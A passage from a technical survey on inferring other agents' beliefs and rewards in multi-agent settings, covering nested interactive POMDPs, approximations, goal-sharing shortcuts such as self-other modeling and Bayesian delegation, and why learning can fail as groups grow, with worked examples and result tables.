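After taking action a_i and making observation o_i, agent i updates its belief by the rule:

b_i′(s′, b_j′, θ_j) ∝ Σ b_i(s, b_j, θ_j) × P(a_j | b_j, θ_j) × T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) × O_i(o_i | s′, a_i, a_j) × O_j(o_j | s′, a_i, a_j) × P(b_j′ | b_j, a_j, o_j)

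The sum runs over the previous s and b_j, and over j's possible actions and observations. For each possibility, agent i does the following:

1. Solve j's decision problem to predict a_j.
2. Predict how the two actions change the physical state.
3. Check how well the new state explains i's own observation.
4. Predict what j observed.
5. Apply j's own update rule to find j's new belief.

The last factor is 1 if j's update leads to b_j′ and 0 otherwise. If j's belief is about i's mind, step 5 repeats the whole calculation from j's point of view. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives an everyday example of inference inside a model. Zoe meets Ali in a bar, infers where he probably works, and uses that inference to choose a bar the next day. A single Bayesian network, the usual diagram of probabilistic dependence, cannot represent her choice.

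With unlimited nesting, the calculation never finishes, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define levels from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the state and about level-0 models of the other agent, and each higher level adds models of the level below it. With M models at each level, solving a level-l problem requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and even a single POMDP can be intractable.

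The finite hierarchy has no common prior and does not require the agents to agree on an equilibrium. But every agent assumes that the others reason less deeply than it does, so when two level-2 agents interact, each underestimates how deeply the other reasons.

### Two levels at the junction

The junction example shows what each level adds. A level-0 driver assumes that the other car goes half the time. A level-1 driver assumes that the other driver is at level 0, and a level-2 driver assumes that the other is at level 1. Both think the other driver is equally likely to be ordinary or aggressive. For simplicity, the drivers choose noisily with β = 10 and consider only the current encounter.

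| Driver's level | Ordinary driver goes | Aggressive driver goes | Probability of aggression after seeing the driver go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Equilibrium with common prior | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A level-1 driver expects the other car to go 74% of the time, so an ordinary level-1 driver nearly always yields. A level-2 driver expects this caution, so an ordinary level-2 driver goes more often.

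Suppose a level-2 driver yields on Monday and the second driver goes. She concludes that he is aggressive with probability 0.92. She also works out what he learned about her. He thinks she is at level 0, where an ordinary driver yields half the time and an aggressive one yields 2% of the time, so he now considers her aggressive with probability 0.03. On Tuesday he will expect her to go with probability 0.52 instead of 0.74. If he is ordinary, his probability of going rises from 0.08 to 0.46.

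If he goes again on Tuesday, that is much weaker evidence of aggression than his going on Monday was. She should raise the odds that he is aggressive from about 12:1 to 25:1. If she ignored what he had learned and treated his policy as stationary, she would raise them to 139:1.

### Making nested reasoning cheaper

Particle filters replace a probability distribution with a limited number of samples. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) applies them at every level of nested belief. Each of agent i's samples contains a physical state and a possible belief for another agent j, which may itself be a set of samples. The method predicts j's action in each sample, moves the sample forward one time step, weights it by how well it explains the observations, and then draws a new set of samples in proportion to the weights.

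The main test was the tiger game, in which two agents each have to open one of two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that brings a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right location 85% of the time. Because the tiger may move whenever either agent opens a door, each agent has to consider what the other believes.

With 1,000 samples, a level-1 belief update took 0.33 seconds, compared with 85 seconds for a method that covered the possible beliefs with a regular grid. A level-2 update took nearly 12 minutes, about 2,100 times as long as at level 1, because the number of samples grows exponentially with the level. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also tested a drone searching for a moving target, with 36 physical states. The drone knew the target's objective and had to infer only the target's location and beliefs, but a level-2 update with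 only 200 samples still took 11 minutes. Computers are much faster now, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the level.

*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) simplifies the model of the other agent. Its method, I-POMDP Lite, assumes that the other agent sees the full physical state and thinks everyone else does too. The other agent's predicted action then depends only on the state, so there are no nested beliefs to track. Computation grows linearly with the number of reasoning levels instead of exponentially.

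The first test of the prediction method used a simulated, fully visible junction with more than 18,000 states. Across 800 encounters with a scripted "human" driver, a car reasoning at level 1 or 2 had a lower combined penalty for accidents and delays than one at level 0. The next test pitted I-POMDP Lite against two opponents in a zero-sum game with ten states. One opponent saw the state only partially, and the other saw it fully.

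| Planner | Steps planned ahead | Planning time | Score against partial view | Score against full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive POMDP, level 1 | 2 | 177 seconds | 13.3 | −37.9 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 24 seconds | 17.4 | 24.7 |

The interactive POMDP ran out of memory when planning three steps ahead. It modelled its opponent as having a partial view, and did very badly when this was false. I-POMDP Lite did well against both kinds of opponent, but it requires the other agent's reward function as an input and leaves out that agent's learning. It therefore avoids the computation that mutual inference requires by omitting most of the problem.

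In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) estimate agents' goals by training networks to propose probable goals at each level of reasoning, then using the interactive POMDP to weight these proposals by how well they explain the behaviour. In one test, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks together on a 20 × 20 grid, and Bob wants to help or hinder her but doesn't know which two she has chosen. To infer Bob's goal, an observer has to consider what Bob has inferred about Alice's. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, which makes 90 combinations.

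The method matched the accuracy of exact inference with six samples. The network that guessed Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, but its guesses were good enough to narrow the search. In a second test, with three cars at a junction, the method predicted the drivers' actions with nine samples about as well as exact inference did with 72. It also did better than the alternatives with four cars, although the networks had trained only on three.

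Some of the computation moves into training, since Jha and colleagues used exact inference to generate the examples of Alice and Bob. They tested the method only up to level 2. The observer did not take part, so the tests do not show how the method would perform if its estimates affected the behaviour it was used to explain.

### How many levels are enough

Stopping after two or three levels is reasonable if deeper beliefs have little effect. In the garden, all the beliefs beyond the third level together have an eighth of the weight of θ₁ when k = 0.5, but more than six times its weight when k = 0.9. At the junction, an ordinary driver's probability of going is 0.50, 0.08, 0.43, 0.11 and 0.40 at levels 0 to 4. These probabilities approach the equilibrium value of 0.25 so slowly that a few levels are a poor approximation.

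But someone predicting a person needs a model only as deep as that person's reasoning. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) limits its model to two levels because most evidence suggests that people rarely go further. Researchers can estimate how deeply people reason from games with known payoffs, such as one in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 chooses 33, and someone who expects the others to choose 33 chooses 22. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments published in 2004 and 2014 as evidence that people usually stop at the second level.

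Mu and colleagues tested whether the depth of agents' reasoning about each other matters, using agents built on Llama 3.3, a 2024 language model. Two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start with the same choice and can see only the partner's previous move. Pairs whose reasoning levels differed by exactly one scored the maximum of 75, while every other pair scored 0. For example, two level-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so neither switches. Two level-2 agents also scored 0, so greater depth does not help by itself.

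They then built an agent that estimates its partner's level by predicting what a partner at level 0, 1 or 2 would do and tracking which predictions are right. It responds to the most successful prediction. This agent scored at least 70 against every fixed level, but two such agents scored 0 together because they kept adapting in the same way at the same time. A version that chose randomly among the predictions, favouring those with better records, scored 68 against a copy of itself. Matching levels mattered less when there were three options and choices were more random. The agents always shared a known reward, so the experiments tested inference about a partner's level but not its goals.

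Tests of nested beliefs can overstate how deeply language models reason. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla together watch someone put a key in a drawer. Answering "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carla thinks the key is?" requires only knowing where the key went, even though the question is phrased as third-order reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) therefore counts the distinct events needed to settle each belief in the question, and concludes that high scores on existing tests do not establish that models reason deeply. These questions also concern beliefs about facts rather than about goals.

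A wrong guess about depth can also bias the inferred reward. Suppose an observer sees an ordinary driver meet many different strangers at the junction, and knows everything except how that driver values both cars going. The true value is 0. With unlimited data, the observer would infer:

| Driver's true level | Observer assumes level 0 | Observer assumes level 1 | Observer assumes level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
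| 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.48 | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

More observations of the same kind cannot correct these errors, because each wrong answer fits the driver's behaviour perfectly. Estimating the driver's level along with the reward doesn't help either, because a level-2 driver who assigns a value of 0 to both cars going behaves exactly like a level-1 driver who assigns it a value of 0.29.

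The observer could tell them apart by watching the driver meet a lorry that clearly cannot stop. The driver then doesn't need to predict what the other vehicle will do, so depth has no effect. A driver who assigns a value of 0 to both vehicles going would go less than 1% of the time, while one who assigns it a value of 0.29 would go 11% of the time.

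## Using one's own reward or a shared goal as the model of the others

*Resonating Minds* (2021) describes full Bayesian inference about a partner's mind as too complex for coordinating on the fly. An agent can avoid most of this inference by assuming that the others are like itself or that everyone has the same goal. Both shortcuts can work well when the assumption is true, as it is in most of the experiments below.

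### Running one's own policy with another goal

An agent that has learned to pursue every goal on a list already has a model of anyone else who pursues one of them. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a method called Self Other-Modeling (SOM). Each agent has a neural network that takes in the situation, the agent's own goal and its guess at the other's goal, and gives a probability for every action. Agent 1 uses the same network π in two ways:

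- to choose its own action: π(s₁; θ₁, θ̂₂)
- to predict agent 2's action: π(s₂; θ̂₂, θ₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the same scene from each agent's position, and θ̂₂ is agent 1's guess at agent 2's goal. After each of agent 2's actions, agent 1 adjusts θ̂₂ in ten small steps, each making that action more probable under agent 1's own network. The network stays fixed until the episode ends, when ordinary reinforcement learning updates it.

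The prediction uses agent 1's true goal, θ₁, so SOM makes the expert assumption.

Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM in three small grid worlds, where two agents moved in turn and could not communicate. In the coin game, each agent has a secret colour, and 12 coins of three colours lie on the grid. Both agents receive:

(coins of agent 1's colour)² + (coins of agent 2's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

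If the agents' colours differ, taking all 12 coins earns 16, while taking only the eight useful ones earns 32. SOM agents collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the useless colour. Two other methods learned to predict the partner's next move without inferring a goal. Their predictions were right about half the time, but agents using them collected as many useless coins as coins of the partner's colour.

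In the recipe game, two agents compete for scarce ingredients. SOM won about 75–80% of its games against agents that did not infer goals, but lost by a large margin to an agent that knew its opponent's recipe. In the door game, one agent must stand on a switch to open the door to the other's goal. SOM's advantage was smaller here, partly because each agent had to learn both roles before its own policy could predict a partner in either role.

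Across the three games, SOM's guess became and stayed correct in roughly 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, four-fifths of these guesses came within the first five steps.

The tests satisfied SOM's main assumption by design, because both agents drew their goals from the same list and learned to pursue all of them. Raileanu and colleagues leave the case of partners with different kinds of reward function to future work.

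### Judging another's experience by one's own reward

SOM infers the other agent's goal from its actions. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, instead estimate how rewarding an event was for the other agent, without treating its choices as evidence of what it wants. They study agents that care about one another's rewards, which helps groups cooperate. Earlier agents of this kind read the others' rewards directly from the simulator, which is impossible outside a simulation.

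Agent 1 trains a model f₁ to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies the model to agent 2's experience:

estimate of r₂ = f₁(o₂, a₂, o₂′)

Here o₂ and o₂′ are agent 2's observations before and after its action a₂. For this to give agent 2's actual reward, both agents must have the same reward function, the rewarding event must be visible in agent 2's experience, and agent 1 must have had a similar experience. During training, each agent receives the others' observations and actions, which strangers would not normally share.

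Even when agents have identical reward functions, predicting another agent's average reward can introduce a bias. Suppose agent 2 opens a box that contains 0 or 2 with equal probability, and agent 1 cannot see which. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 1. If agent 1 has also earned 1, their rewards look equal, although one agent is always ahead by 1. This does not affect, on average, an agent that only wants the others to do well, but an agent that dislikes inequality will underestimate how much there is. More training data will not help, because 1 is the correct average.

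Mohamed and colleagues used three games in which selfish learners do badly:

- **Escape Room.** Three of five agents must each pay 1 to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each.
- **Clean Up.** Apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, which earns nothing.
- **Commons Harvest.** Apples grow back only near other apples, so agents have to leave some uneaten.

The table gives the group's total reward, averaged over eight runs. The benevolent agents value the others' average reward as well as their own.

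| Game | Agents | Selfish | Benevolent, see true rewards | Benevolent, estimate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | 5 | −0.3 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Clean Up | 5 | 248 | 1,530 | 1,286 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 211 | 657 | 416 |

Agents needed only estimated rewards to cooperate in all three games. The estimates worked least well in Commons Harvest, where agents can fire a beam that takes 50 points from whoever it hits. This penalty dominated what the reward model learned. In Clean Up, the agents that saw true rewards produced more in total, but the poorest of them earned nothing, while the poorest agent in the groups that estimated rewards earned 83.

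Agents that disliked inequality produced more in Clean Up when using estimated rewards than when using true rewards (1,353 versus 964). But the agents using estimates also considered what each agent could expect to earn next, while the agents using true rewards did not. This addition roughly doubled their output, so the result does not show that hiding true rewards helps.

In another test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, so the others misjudged those two agents' rewards. The groups that estimated rewards still divided them more evenly. However, even agents that saw the true rewards did not act on the difference, so Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the test cannot show whether misjudging rewards does harm.

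### Preferences that differ in kind

An apple worth 2 instead of 1 is still good for the agent that eats it. Two neighbours could differ more than this if one has only ever wanted a lawn or a vegetable patch and the other lets nettles grow because she likes the butterflies whose caterpillars feed on them.

Using SOM, the first neighbour works out how she would behave with each of her own possible goals. She would leave the nettles standing on 10% of afternoons if she wanted a lawn, and on 2% if she wanted vegetables. The second neighbour leaves them every afternoon, so the first infers that the second wants a lawn. If she used Bayes' rule with the same probabilities and began with even odds, she would be 99% sure of this after three afternoons. The second neighbour actually wants butterflies, but the first cannot infer this however long she watches, because butterflies are not among the goals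 she considers.

The error is worse when the first neighbour uses her own reward model to estimate the second neighbour's reward. Her only experience of nettles is being stung, so her model assigns a nettle patch a reward of −1. She concludes that the second neighbour is miserable and, if she is benevolent, pulls up the nettles as a favour.

SOM at least gives some warning of a problem, because its best explanation assigns each afternoon's behaviour a probability of only 10%. The self-referenced estimate makes no prediction about what the second neighbour will do, so nothing she does can contradict it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest combining their method with IRL by having an agent start from its own reward model and correct it by watching the others' choices, but they have not tested this.

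### A goal that belongs to the pair

When two people carry a table, each mainly needs to know where they are taking it. Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, model such tasks by giving each agent one belief about what the pair is doing together. In their simulation, two agents start at opposite ends of a maze and succeed if they both press the red button or both press the blue one. Each agent assigns probabilities to four joint goals: both red, both blue, and the two combinations in which they press different buttons.

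An agent updates this belief from both agents' positions, because an agent close to the red button is probably heading for it. In simplified form, the probability that an agent is heading for red is its distance from blue divided by the sum of its distances from the two buttons. Suppose both agents start by giving "both red" and "both blue" a probability of 0.5 each. One then reaches a square 1 step from red and 3 from blue, while the other is still midway between the buttons. Both agents now give "both red" a probability of 0.75.

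Each agent then compares routes, preferring those that are likely to end in success and those that reduce uncertainty about the joint goal. The short route to either button takes three moves through the middle of the maze and does not reveal which button the agent has chosen until the last move. The long route takes five moves around the edge but reveals the choice much sooner.

When neither agent began with a preference, pairs often failed at first because both were guessing. Over 15 trials, their beliefs converged and their performance became almost perfect. Maisto and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents learned whether each trial had succeeded but could not infer anything from each other's positions. These pairs kept switching between buttons and did much worse.

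In a second simulation, only one agent, the leader, knew that the goal was red. The leader usually took the long route in the early trials and switched to the short one after about ten, once the follower had worked out the goal. Without the preference for reducing uncertainty, leaders took the long route less often and the agents were slower to succeed. People in an earlier experiment with a similar maze also took the short route mainly when they thought their partner already knew the goal.

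The leader does this without a nested belief. It is certain that it will press red but unsure which button the follower will press, and it uses this uncertainty in place of the follower's uncertainty about the goal. The substitution works if the follower will cooperate as soon as it knows the goal. But the leader would be just as unsure about a partner who already knows that the leader wants red and has not decided whether to go along. That partner would learn nothing new from seeing the leader take the long route.

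### Dividing the work in a kitchen

Partners who agree on a goal still have to decide who does what. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, study simulated cooks who all know the recipe and share one reward but cannot communicate. In their method, *Bayesian delegation*, each cook keeps a belief over allocations of cooks to tasks. With two cooks and two tasks there are four allocations, including the two in which both cooks work on the same task. After every step, each cook applies Bayes' rule:

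P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Π exp(β Q_i(s, a_i))

The product runs over all cooks and all past steps, and Q_i is the value of cook i's action for the task the allocation gives to cook i. The prior favours tasks the cooks can finish quickly.

For example, suppose the four allocations start out equally likely, and a step towards the tomato or the lettuce is worth 1 more to a cook who is chopping that ingredient than to one who is chopping the other. With β = 1.3, the value used in the paper, a cook is about 3.7 times as likely to step towards an ingredient if their task is to chop it. If the first cook steps towards the tomato and the second towards the lettuce, the probability of that division of labour rises from 0.25 to 0.62.

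Each cook then adopts the most probable allocation, including its own part. If the allocation gives them separate tasks, each plans around the other's likely movements. If it gives them the same task, each imagines a central planner directing both and carries out its own share of the plan. This lets them work out how to pass food across a counter that neither can cross.

Each cook ignores its own private intentions and uses only what everyone could see. The cooks' beliefs therefore stay close together without any of them modelling the others' beliefs, though random variation in their planning can produce small differences. N-PACE also relies on both agents doing the same calculation, but each of its agents has a private objective, whereas the cooks only need to infer each other's current plans.

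Wu, Wang and colleagues tested teams of two and three in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps. The table shows the average number of steps taken.

| Method | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, no learning from behaviour | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Learning from behaviour, uniform prior | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Each cook does its own quickest task | 71.1 | 75.9 |

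With two cooks, most of the benefit came from the prior, and learning from behaviour saved only about two steps, compared with seven for three cooks. Learning mattered most when cooks had to agree on an order of work, as with a salad they could assemble in three ways. Without learning, two cooks would sometimes stand still, one holding a plate and the other some lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down.

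The method also worked with partners who used other rules. In *Too many cooks*, an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) report that a Bayesian cook took 58.9 steps with a partner who always did its own quickest task, while two cooks who both followed that rule took 71.1. In the 2021 paper, 60 people watched short scenes and judged which task each cook was doing. Bayesian delegation matched their judgements more closely than any alternative did.

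None of the tests had more than three cooks. Wu, Wang and colleagues expect larger groups to need conventions or a hierarchy as well. A shared recipe can also change. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) points out that Bayesian delegation and related methods assume a fixed goal and do not work when goals keep changing. In its example, a burger order arrives while two people are making a salad, and one tells the other to finish the salad while she starts the burger.

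### One reward for a whole team

The cooks know what their team is trying to achieve. An agent that joins an unfamiliar team may have to infer this too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, treat the team as if it had a single reward function, such as a weighted sum of safety and aggression, and infer the weights. Their method has three steps:

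1. Before meeting the team, draw many sets of weights at random. For each set, train a substitute team, record how it behaves, and train the AI agents to help it.
2. Watch the real team and compare its actions with the recordings.
3. Average the weights according to their probability, and have the AI agents act as they learned to for that average.

The comparison in step 2 uses the formula:

P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × Π Σ k(x_i, x_j) w_j(R)

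Here x_i is an observed situation and action, x_j is a recorded one, and k is larger when the two are more alike. The weight w_j(R) is larger when the substitute team in recording j had a reward close to R. The sum runs over the recordings and the product over the observations. Evaluating the formula doesn't require solving a game, so the AI agents can update their estimate while they work.

Zhang and colleagues prove that learning from the inferred reward leads to the best policy if the estimate of that reward is unbiased. However, they support this condition only by showing that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow without limit, so it could still be biased after a short encounter.

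The method was tested in the battle game StarCraft, with teams that varied in how much they valued keeping their own units healthy and damaging the enemy. On one map, the AI agents joined 11 teams and were the best partners for nine of them. The average reward was 2.31, compared with 2.07 for partners that always played aggressively and 1.80 for the best partners trained to cope with many teams at once. In a simpler pursuit game, the unknown agents changed their behaviour every 20 rounds, and the AI agents adapted within five to ten rounds.

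These AI agents have no objective of their own, and their teammates do not try to infer one. The method therefore solves a one-sided inference problem, much like an assistance game with a team in place of the human.

### Goals that only partly coincide

Three of the 11 StarCraft teams mixed different styles of play. With a mixture of conservative and aggressive play, the AI agents scored 2.21, compared with 1.87 for the best alternative. So a single inferred reward can be useful even when teammates differ, but a team score does not measure whether each teammate achieved its own objective.

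A single reward can also predict individual behaviour badly. Suppose one teammate gives safety a weight of 0.8 and damage 0.2, and another does the reverse. Each chooses between a move that adds 1 to safety and a move that adds 1 to damage, with β = 5. The first makes the safe move 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time. A shared reward with both weights at 0.5 predicts that each will make it 50% of the time. The average weights are enough for a helper that only wants to maximise the sum of their rewards, but a helper that has to avoid getting in their way needs to know which teammate has which weights.

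Joint-goal inference has trouble when the partners are committed to different goals. Maisto and colleagues occasionally made one agent suddenly certain that the pair should press the other button. The agents then usually failed for one or a few trials before they agreed again. They could recover because neither cared which button they pressed, as long as both pressed the same one. Maisto and colleagues leave partly competitive tasks to future work.

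Two drivers at the junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first. A joint-goal method could treat "the first driver goes" and "the second driver goes" as the two possible tasks. If neither driver strongly expects one or the other, whoever accelerates first goes and the other yields. If each is sure of going first, neither yields, and they have no other trial in which to correct the mistake.

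Even when the drivers agree, the joint goal reveals little about what either of them wants. Both may become certain that the task is "the first driver goes", although this outcome is worth 1.5 to the first driver and only 0.5 to the second. Someone who treated the agreed task as the second driver's objective would wrongly conclude that she likes to wait.

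## From two agents to many

With a third car at the junction, each driver has more to infer, and it is harder to tell whom a driver is reacting to. A learning rule that works for two drivers can also fail with three. Researchers often write their methods for any number of agents, but they have tested mutual inference mostly on pairs.

### How the number of unknowns grows

If each of N agents has one of K possible rewards, an observer has K^N combinations to consider. If the agents are also inferring one another's rewards, each holds N − 1 estimates, for a total of N(N − 1). Each of these estimates matters to the other N − 1 agents, so there are N(N − 1)² estimates of estimates. The table uses K = 10.

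| Agents | Combinations of rewards | Estimates of others' rewards | Estimates of those estimates | Estimates if everyone shares them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 90 | 810 | 10 |

The last column applies when all the agents hold the same public estimate of each agent, as in N-PACE. Soltanian and Zhang describe this kind of learning as effectively centralised, although each agent learns on its own.

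Sharing can also reduce the number of combinations. If the drivers' rewards are independent at first, and each driver acts only on her own reward and the public record, her actions are evidence only about her own reward. Ten lists of ten probabilities can then replace the ten billion combinations. This doesn't work under the expert assumption that every driver knows everyone's reward, because each action then depends on all ten rewards.

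A public record is harder to maintain in a larger group. Two drivers both see everything that happens between them. With three drivers, a lorry may block the third driver's view just as the first waves the second through. The third driver's record is then out of date, and the other two may not realise it.

Agents who know all the rewards still have to solve the game. Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025) report in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* that solving time grows with the cube of the number of players, so a game with ten cars takes about 125 times as long as one with two. Most earlier game-theoretic planners handled only a few agents, often five or fewer.

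### Whose presence explains an action

Suppose a driver brakes only if she thinks at least one other driver is aggressive. Before she brakes, an observer assigns a probability of 0.2 to her thinking that any particular driver is aggressive. If there is only one other driver and she brakes, she must think that driver is aggressive. With two others, the probability for each rises to 0.2/0.36 ≈ 0.56. With nine others, it rises only to 0.23, so the observer learns almost nothing from her braking about what she thinks of any one of them.

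Ruling out one explanation also makes the other more likely. If the observer learns that the observed driver could not see one of the two other cars, the probability that she considers the remaining driver aggressive rises from 0.56 to 1.

In the garden example, a neighbour who is keeping up with two others works θ₁ hours plus k times the total she expects from both. An observer who knows θ₁ and k can calculate that total from her hours, but not how she divides it between the two, even after more weeks of the same behaviour. The observer would learn more if one of the two went on holiday, because the first neighbour's hours would then depend only on what she expected from the other. Villin and Dimitrakakis similarly changed who the agents acted with to separate their rewards.

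Even with two cars, more than one set of mistaken beliefs could explain the lane-change deadlock. Khan and colleagues say that developing methods to reason about several explanations at once is an open challenge.

### Learning that fails in larger groups

The garden example extends to N neighbours if each one minimises:

(a_i − θ_i − k Σ a_j)²

The sum runs over all the other neighbours. Suppose they all have the same θ, and each estimates every other neighbour's θ as θ + e, where e is the error. Each finds the equilibrium of the game she thinks she is playing, and works:

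a = θ/D + k(N − 1)e / (D(1 + k)), where D = 1 − k(N − 1)

The first term is what everyone would work with full knowledge. A neighbour who makes the expert assumption then asks which θ would have produced these hours if the others had known her own θ and each other's. Her answer is:

new estimate = (1 + k)D a − kθ = θ + k(N − 1)e

The error is therefore k(N − 1) times what it was the week before. For two neighbours the multiplier is k, as in the original example.

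When k is positive, the game may have no equilibrium. With k = 0.5 and three neighbours, each wants to work θ hours more than the average of the other two, which they cannot all do. When k is negative, each neighbour works less if the others work more, and there is an equilibrium for any number of neighbours, but neighbours who make the expert assumption may never reach it. The table shows their estimates of one another's θ when k = −0.5, the true value is 1 and every estimate starts at 0.8.

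| Neighbours | Error multiplier | After week 1 | After week 2 | After week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 1.30 | 0.55 | 1.68 |

With two neighbours, the estimates approach the truth. With three, they alternate forever between the same two wrong values, and with four, they get further from the truth every week. In the fourth week, each of the four would want to work −0.41 hours.

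The result changes if each neighbour reacts to the average of the others' hours instead of the total. This divides k by N − 1, so the error multiplier is k however many neighbours there are. Averaging may be realistic for people who compare their gardens with the rest of the street, but it is less realistic at a junction, where a fourth car does not make the other two any easier to avoid.

Neighbours who know that all the estimates started at 0.8 avoid the problem. Each knows what the others expected when they chose their hours, so she can solve for their θ, and her estimates are correct after one week, even in a large group.

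Averaging the values inferred from all the weeks also helps. It slowed learning in the two-neighbour example with k = 0.5, but here it reduces the overshooting. The four neighbours' successive estimates become 1.30, 0.93 and 0.99. Even with averaging, the error in a group of 20 would grow to about 180 times its original size before it began to shrink.

Economists found the same thresholds in a model of competing firms. In 1960 Theocharis studied firms that sell the same product and repeatedly choose how much to produce, each responding to what its rivals produced last time. With linear demand and constant marginal costs, a firm does best to cut its output by half a unit for every extra unit its rivals produce, which corresponds to k = −0.5. As Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) recount, Theocharis found the equilibrium stable with two sellers, oscillating with three and unstable with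 more. Each firm wrongly expects its rivals to repeat last period's output, and does not infer their rewards.

McManus and Quandt published corrections to this result in 1961, and later work relaxed the assumption that every firm reacts in the same way. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) mixes firms that respond to last period's output with more sophisticated ones, and obtains the three-firm threshold as a special case. For example, if two of four firms always produce the equilibrium quantity, the other two react only to each other's mistakes, and the multiplier returns to −0.5. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) shows that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors can make the market stable under a wider range of conditions. The number of agents therefore does not determine stability by itself.

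### Methods for any number, tests with two

Soltanian and Zhang present N-PACE for two agents, "without loss of generality to more agents". The equations do extend, with one public estimate per agent, but settings that work for two agents may not work for more. In the garden with k = −0.5, suppose the neighbours use N-PACE's simple update with a learning rate of 1. With two neighbours, the size of the error falls by 22% a week. With three it grows by 25% a week, and with four by 56%. This happens because each neighbour's hours depend more strongly on her own θ in a larger group, so the same learning rate produces larger corrections. The Bayesian update that Soltanian and Zhang used in their simulations adjusts the size of its own corrections and might avoid this, but all three simulations had two agents.

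Other methods show a similar gap between the number of agents in the theory and the number in the tests:

| Method | Agents in the theory | Most agents in a test | Who makes the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltanian and Zhang | Two, with a claim to extend to more | 2 | Each agent, to decide how to act |
| Khan and colleagues | Any number | 2 | An outside observer |
| Caliskan and colleagues | Any number | 2 | Each agent, without using it to act |
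| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Any number | 3 | Each cook, about tasks and not rewards |
| Haynam and colleagues | Any number | 4 | An outside observer |

Success with two agents is weak evidence about larger groups, since the garden example first fails with three.

### Modelling only the agents that matter

Drivers in dense traffic cannot watch every vehicle, and they usually do not need to. Qiu and colleagues apply this idea to robots. Their method works as follows:

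1. A neural network, the Player Selection Network, looks at everyone's recent movements and gives each of the other agents a score between 0 and 1.
2. The robot keeps the agents that score above 0.5.
3. It solves a game that contains only those agents and itself, takes one step and repeats the process.

With 20 agents there are 524,288 possible selections, too many to compare one by one. During training, the scores instead weight the penalty for coming close to each agent, so the network can learn by small adjustments. Training favours small selections and, for prediction, also those that reproduce the path an agent actually took. In that case, the selection is in effect a guess at which agents' presence explains the path.

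In simulations with ten agents, the robot's game had fewer than three players on average, including the robot. If solving time grows with the cube of the number of players, a game with three players takes about one thirty-seventh as long as one with ten. The robot's smallest distance from another agent averaged 0.50 metres, compared with 0.57 metres when its game included every agent.

A second network estimates each agent's destination from its past movements. The table gives Qiu and colleagues' average error, in metres, in predicting an agent's path with and without knowing the destinations. The simple alternative keeps every agent within a fixed distance.

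| How the method selects agents | 4 agents, goals known | 4 agents, goals inferred | 10 agents, goals known | 10 agents, goals inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player Selection Network | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Fixed distance | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The selection rule made little difference, but having to infer the goals increased the network's error by 63% with four agents and 91% with ten. The test with 20 agents used only known goals. On recordings of ten real pedestrians, both selection rules gave an error of about 0.50 metres, and the network's smaller game predicted better than a game with all ten people.

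These experiments do not test mutual inference. The goal network was trained on simulated agents who knew one another's destinations and had already reached an equilibrium. Agents who were still inferring those destinations would move differently, and the training data included no such movements.

### Pedestrians at a campus crossing

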